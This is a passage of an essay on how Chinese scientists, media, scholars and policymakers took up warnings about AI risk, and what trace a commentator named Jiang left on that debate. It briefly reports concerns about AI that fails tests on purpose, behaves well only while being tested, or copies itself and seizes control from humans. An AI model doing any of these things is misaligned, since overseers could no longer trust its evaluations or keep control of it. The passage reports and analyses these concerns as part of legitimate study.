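Participants in the Venice dialogue of September 2024 proposed the kind of enforcement that Jiang's position lacked. Under their plan, as excerpted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross the red lines, and states could make market access depend on meeting global standards. The first requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer. Wei Hui had taken the opposite view in 2017, treating poor understanding of the harms as a reason to carry on.

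Yao's warning about deceptive models extends Jiang's point about machines that fail tests on purpose, because a model may also behave well only while someone is testing it. Systems that are safe by design, the third Shanghai demand, would avoid this problem, but nobody knows how to build them. Zhou Bowen (周伯文), the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has made safety by design a goal of the laboratory's SafeWork project. But Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an English-language survey of the views of Zhou, Huang and the computer scientist Zhang Bo, finds no obvious fundamental difference between the training of one SafeWork model and the standard methods.

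In October 2025 Yao went beyond red lines and signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute, the American nonprofit that organised the call, lists him among the signatories, and The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also names Zhang Ya-Qin. Russell, quoted by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, said this was not a ban in the usual sense, since it only required adequate safety measures. He is right that the prohibition could be lifted, but it would apply to everyone until the conditions were met.

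Yao therefore endorsed more restraint on superintelligence than Jiang was willing to ask of China after conceding the race. Jiang's principle is stricter in another respect, because he named no condition under which work could resume on a technology stopped at the source. The demand for public support resembles Jiang's question about who gave permission for a project.

Huang and Zeng had both signed the same institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause on models beyond GPT-4. Logogram reports that Huang later said people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear of its sharpness. The comparison works for cyberattacks, where defenders can repair the weaknesses that attackers find, but he didn't explain what would shield people from a machine more capable than they are. Logogram also notes that his academy has produced little safety research. In the panel discussion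 translated by Bit Wise (2024), in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, the academy's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江), said he had heard that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear plant equipment goes into safety. He asked whether the share for AI, which might also lead to human extinction, should be 10% or 15%.

Xue's position is less clear. He told *People's Daily* that more people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he described the danger of AI improving itself without engineers and said that people had to avoid that stage, but he didn't answer the question.

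Lin's objection that other countries will carry on applies to all these proposals. Zeng concedes part of it. He thinks one country might create the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everybody would take cooperation. Hinton told Jin and Qian (2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*) that every country wants to prevent an AI takeover and would gladly share a good way of doing so. That is a reason to share safety methods, but a weaker reason for a government to hold back if it believes it can already control what it is building.

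In his Shanghai speech, Hinton also compared AI to a tiger cub, the image Jiang had used eight years earlier. Hinton said that a person who keeps a tiger cub must either train it not to attack or get rid of it, and that people have no way to get rid of AI. Jiang had asked whether to keep a tiger at all. Jiang's version came from a common idiom, and nothing indicates that Hinton borrowed it from him.

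Companies may not follow the scientists' advice. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as regulatory compliance, while regulators concentrated on information security. Loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. The scientists' own emphasis has also shifted. The declaration from their 2026 London dialogue is mainly about misuse (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). It warns that groups with minimal technical capacity will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and mentions loss of control among the broader challenges.

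### Where their concern came from

None of these scientists and advisers credits Jiang in the statements and interviews described here. Some give their own technical reasons. Yao points to missing guarantees, and Zhang Bo (张钹), who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, points to neural networks that are hard to control. Logogram quotes a 2022 speech in which Zhang said that researchers had expected to lose control only when robots came close to human intelligence, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, which gives him a commercial reason to stress the problem.

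In January 2015, before Jiang's remarks appeared that April, Huang published a newspaper article asking whether humans could build a "superbrain". According to Logogram's summary, he based his argument on brain simulation and the pace of technical progress, expected machines to improve themselves, and hoped that they would be less narrow-minded than people. The 23 references in the 2021 paper he co-wrote include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Isaac Asimov's science fiction collection *I, Robot*, but nothing by Jiang.

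Foreign writing was also reaching a wider Chinese public by then. In *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory"), published in the China Computer Federation's magazine, Wang Weilian (2015) complained about an American blogger's essay on superintelligence. The essay had appeared in January 2015, and by February a Chinese translation was circulating widely on WeChat. Nine years later, Bit Wise was similarly describing how Chinese media quickly translated interviews with Bengio and Russell. All seven references in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun's (2023) report on a survey of Chinese opinion, come from foreign researchers or news outlets.

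Personal contact is easy to document from 2023 onwards. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* names Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio and Russell as the conveners of the first dialogue, in October 2023. Zhang and Zeng had already signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which warned of extinction. Shared signatures don't establish who persuaded whom, and Yao may have been worried long before he helped to convene the dialogue.

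Chinese scientists could have come across Jiang's arguments in the reprint of Liu Liyuan's feature or the *Wenhui Daily* round table. His absence from their reference lists is weak evidence that they ignored him, since engineers seldom cite newspaper interviews. But he is also not among the nine expert advisers listed in Fudan University's July 2026 report on the risks of superintelligence, although several of them are philosophers and one, Yan Hongxiu (闫宏秀), comes from his university.

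Logogram argues that statements by scientists such as Huang and Zhou shape what ordinary Chinese people think of AI. Many were speeches in Chinese to domestic audiences, and they are among the most prominent and authoritative Chinese views available to people with a moderate interest in AI. This is a reasonable inference about who leads the debate now, though Logogram has no audience data and warns that political limits affect what experts say in public. It doesn't mention Jiang, which is unsurprising in a survey of three AI scientists. Most of the statements it quotes date from after the 2017 round table, so they can't show whose warnings had prepared the public to listen.

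## What traces his warnings have left in media, scholarship, opinion and policy

Jiang could have mattered by warning people early, by giving other writers arguments they later used, or by changing what the public and the government thought. Each needs its own evidence, because a person can warn early and be ignored, and a government can reach the same view as a commentator without having heard of him.

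### Was Jiang early?

*Wenhui Daily* printed Jiang's first remarks on 17 April 2015. Hawking had already told the BBC that thinking machines might one day take over from people, and Dowe (2014), in *Is Stephen Hawking right to worry about artificial intelligence?*, credited him with reviving the debate. In January 2015 Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI experts signed an open letter on AI, and in February the American essay on superintelligence spread on WeChat. The feature in which Liu Liyuan quoted Jiang opened with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast that computers would surpass human intelligence by 2045 and later cited Hawking's warning, so readers met Jiang's view alongside better-known ones.

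Two months later, in June 2015, Wang Weilian, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, told readers of a Chinese computing magazine that they need not worry about their safety. He spent most of the article on Kurzweil, whom he accused of exploiting people's fears to sell junk science and expensive health pills. He did not mention Jiang, and evidently thought the alarm came from abroad.

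Jiang was still well ahead of AlphaGo's victories, which made AI a popular subject in China. The program beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, 60 Chinese and Korean players online in January 2017, and Ke Jie that May. At the July round table, *Wenhui Daily* reported, Yu Hai said that Ke's defeat had made many people worry about human dignity. Wei Hui added that Chinese companies had set up AI research departments only after AlphaGo's success.

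By then many others were also discussing AI publicly. On 27 April 2017 the financial news site 新浪财经 (2017) published, in English and Chinese, a speech in which Hawking warned that AI could develop a will that conflicts with ours. The science site 知识分子 ("The Intellectual") also published it. In late June Kai-Fu Lee (李开复), founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, wrote in *The New York Times* that AI was a tool and not a form of intelligence, but would bring unprecedented economic imbalance and might change the global balance of power. Harari lectured in Beijing on 6 July, two days before the round table. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its national AI plan the same month.

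Some of these rival influences were present in the hall. The engineer who questioned Yu about inorganic beings had taken the idea from Harari's Beijing lecture, and *Wenhui Daily* gave Yu's answer its own headline. Wei and Jiang both cited Hawking. A listener who went home frightened might have been influenced by any of these people, or by watching Ke Jie lose. What the listener feared can help identify the source, since someone worried about the balance of power between countries had more likely read Lee. But Hawking had also made famous the two outcomes Jiang stressed, mass unemployment and human extinction.

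### Newspaper space and audiences

A science journal reprinted the 2015 feature under further reading, with a milder title that dropped the newspaper's word "terminator".

On 18 July 2017 *Wenhui Daily* gave the round table a full page, and the next day it gave another to Wei's lecture and the audience's questions. It also put the audio on Ximalaya, a popular listening app. The line above the headline named Jiang first among the four speakers, although Wei was the main guest. The paper gave no listener numbers and no sales figures for the new book that Jiang mentioned on stage.

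The event was the 112th in the newspaper's lecture series, which later returned to the subject without Jiang. In April 2019 the legal scholar Feng Xiang (冯象) took questions on what people fear about AI, and *Wenhui Daily* (2019) published the exchange as *冯象：人工智能让我们害怕什么？* ("Feng Xiang: What makes us afraid of AI?"). Like Jiang, Feng thought that machines might destroy humanity, but he blamed capitalism. He said that a machine trained in a society that puts self-interest first would learn to pursue its own interests, and that this would be the beginning of the end. The paper's editors wanted scholars who would discuss the danger, and Jiang was one of several they could call on.

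Jiang is harder to find in coverage further from *Wenhui Daily*. In July 2017 the journal that had reprinted the 2015 feature ran an overview of the dispute, *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* ("Will AI threaten humanity? Opinions are polarised"). Zhu Yehua (2017) named Lee, Hawking and Musk among those who saw a threat. Most of the reassurance came from Chinese scientists, including Wang Feiyue (王飞跃) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said that where AI was actually in use, workers had only changed roles, not lost their jobs. Jiang's question about whether the new jobs would also be automated would have been a good reply, as would the Hangzhou workshop described at the round table.

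Zhu's overview does not mention Jiang, though an article of this kind ought to include a prominent Chinese critic of AI. The timing partly excuses the omission, because the latest event Zhu mentions took place on 15 July, three days before *Wenhui Daily* printed the round table. But Zhu's own journal had published Jiang's remarks in 2015. Zhu quoted no other humanities scholar either, so the omission may have more to do with whom a science journal consults than with Jiang.

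After Hawking died in March 2018, the business site Huxiu (2018) published *霍金"人工智能威胁论"是未雨绸缪还是危言耸听?* ("Is Hawking's 'AI threat theory' foresight or scaremongering?"). The writer thought mass unemployment was not yet close, because replacing workers with machines on a large scale should speed up labour productivity growth, and China's had slowed from 9.02% in 2009 to 6.85% in 2017. Like Jiang, the writer asked whether new jobs would make up for the lost ones in twenty or thirty years, and feared that unemployment and inequality could build up until they threatened social stability. The article credits Hawking and Musk with warnings about AI and never mentions Jiang. His points may have spread without his name, but more probably they were obvious enough for several people to think of them.

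Harari reached a far larger audience. A Chinese newspaper supplement, 读品周刊 (2024), put worldwide sales of all his books at 46 million copies in more than 65 languages when it presented his new book on the threat from AI. That figure doesn't measure how many Chinese readers got their view of AI from him, but it makes it hard to give much weight to a newspaper page and a hall of 300 in a country the size of China.

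### Who took up his arguments

The clearest case of someone repeating Jiang is Yu Hai, a sociologist at another university. At the round table he recalled Jiang's saying that humanity was playing with its two most dangerous fires, biotechnology and AI, which is close to what Jiang had told Liu Liyuan in 2015. The remark may not show lasting influence, because Yu was moderating the discussion with Jiang sitting beside him, and moderators usually look up what their guests have said.

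Liu also quoted Chen Zifu (陈自富) in 2015. Chen had trained in computing and was writing a doctorate in Jiang's field, the history of science, at Jiang's university. He agreed with Jiang that nobody could control what values a machine would form from human knowledge, but he was much more cautious about the timetable. He said that even the most optimistic computer scientists expected a machine to match one person's intellect, excluding emotion and will, only sometime this century.

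Scholars leave a better record because they have to cite their sources. Wang Yanyu's 2020 review of AI risk has 52 references. Sixteen are to works by Chinese authors, including four by Liu Yidong and two by the roboticist Chen Xiaoping (陈小平), but none is to Jiang. The omission is more significant because Wang works at an institute for the history of science, Jiang's discipline, and was reviewing the danger Jiang had warned about.

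Yuan Wei doesn't cite Jiang either. His examples of people who feared that machines would rule or destroy humanity are Hawking, Kurzweil and Zhao Tingyang, and he draws on Harari for the prospect of an elite that upgrades itself. His source for Hawking is a Chinese translation of a speech, which appeared on 27 April 2017. Hawking's influence can therefore be traced from the speech, through the translation, to Yuan's response four years later.

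Two articles aren't enough to settle the matter, and there is no citation count for Jiang's writing on AI to supplement them. A reader could also have picked up the idea from his newspaper remarks and later cited Hawking for it, since Hawking is the safer source.

Without citations, a similar conclusion doesn't show that Jiang influenced a writer. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei hold, as Jiang does, that people shouldn't do everything that technology allows, but they support this with traditional Chinese thought, which they could have read without his help. Tracing an idea that few other people had would be a better test. The best candidate is Jiang's suggestion that machines might secretly agree to fail the Turing test, since a writer who repeated it with his details would probably have got it from him. His tiger cub comparison is less useful because Hinton has a version of it too.

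The amount of Chinese writing on AI risk doesn't show how much influence Jiang's warnings had either. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of anti-intellectualism in legal research on AI"), Liu Yanhong (2019) observed that work on AI in criminal law had grown explosively since 2017, and suggested that the national plan had prompted it. Liu thought much of this work followed fashion, with scholars attaching AI to whatever legal topic they liked and inventing false problems. If Liu is right, the increase in articles after 2017 reflects the government's interest in AI at least as much as anyone's success in raising the alarm.

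### Public opinion

If Jiang's warnings frightened the Chinese public, the fear is not obvious today. Xue Lan told *People's Daily* in July 2026, in the interview that Pekingnology translated, that China was among the countries with the most positive attitudes to AI. He said his students in Shanghai had found it almost impossible to get tickets for that month's AI exhibition. Xue is a policy adviser giving his impression, and people can be eager to see a technology that also worries them.

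Zhang Xueyi, Zhou Zhou and Zheng Yuhan of Southeast University in Nanjing examined more precisely what concerns people about AI in *公众人工智能价值敏感性的测度解析* ("Measuring the public's sensitivity to values in AI"). They used a statistical model that estimates an underlying attitude from several answers, then tests which personal characteristics are associated with it. People were most concerned about transparency, followed by fair algorithms, the protection of jobs, and clarity about who is responsible when something goes wrong. They had little concern about information security or environmental damage. Concern varied significantly with age and education, but not with sex or occupation.

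Jiang and Wei had both raised the issues of jobs and responsibility in 2017. The three researchers do not name human survival among the leading concerns, but they were studying values that engineers should design into products, so their study was unlikely to detect a fear of extinction. Zeng and Sun came closer to Jiang's question by asking in their survey whether China should develop strong AI at all.

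A survey of this type can't show Jiang's influence, because it records what people think at one moment and not where they got their views. To credit Jiang, a researcher would have to ask people before and after they read him, or compare his readers with similar people who had never heard of him. Even a sudden rise in fear during 2017 couldn't be attributed to him, because AlphaGo, Hawking, Lee, Harari and Jiang all reached the public within a few months. Xu Yingjin also blames science fiction films for much of the panic, which Xu considers needless. China's optimism doesn't prove that Jiang failed, either, because it might be even greater without critics like him.

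### Policy

The national plan of July 2017 set the goal of bringing China's AI to a world-leading level by 2030. This goal is the opposite of stopping a dangerous technology at the source. It is closer to Jiang's concession that China had no choice but to develop AI, but he said this on 8 July, too late to have shaped a plan issued that month. His 2015 remarks were early enough to have shaped it, but they did not advise developing AI.

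Tan Tieniu discussed the dangers of AI in a 2018 lecture to the national legislature. He divided opinion into an "angel camp" and a "devil camp", and said the second considered AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons and a possible cause of a third world war, but he named nobody in it. His evidence of risk was a report by 14 institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge and the American company OpenAI, on malicious uses of AI. He listed a loss of control over security among the social problems AI might cause, alongside lost privacy and disorder in law and ethics. But he also told the legislators that general AI was only in its starting phase, which made Jiang's scenario look remote.

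Other official and semi-official documents of those years dealt with more immediate problems. Wang Yanyu describes a 2018 white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology that sorted AI risks into network, data, algorithm, information, social and national security. An April 2019 report by the national AI standards group covered the ethical risks of algorithms, data and applications. Neither made the loss of human control a separate category. Wang complained in 2020 that Chinese scholars had mostly studied a similarly narrow range of risks, or a single field.

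Loss of control has since entered official guidance. In September 2024 a national cybersecurity standards committee warned in its AI Safety Governance Framework that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. In a second version a year later, the committee made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Jiang had imagined a networked machine with similar powers in 2015, but the scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 are a likelier source, because only six months before the first version they had called for a ban on systems that copy themselves or seek power.

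Documents like these seldom name the commentators who influenced them, so Jiang's absence is only weak evidence that he had no influence. Their reasoning is better evidence, and it differs from his. The committee wants developers and users to manage the risks of a technology that China continues to build, while Jiang's distinctive demand was that people first decide whether to build it. Drafts, minutes or an official's memoir could still show that someone involved in the drafting had read him, but the published texts can't, because the drafters could have taken the same warning from Hawking, foreign researchers or the Chinese scientists who advise them.
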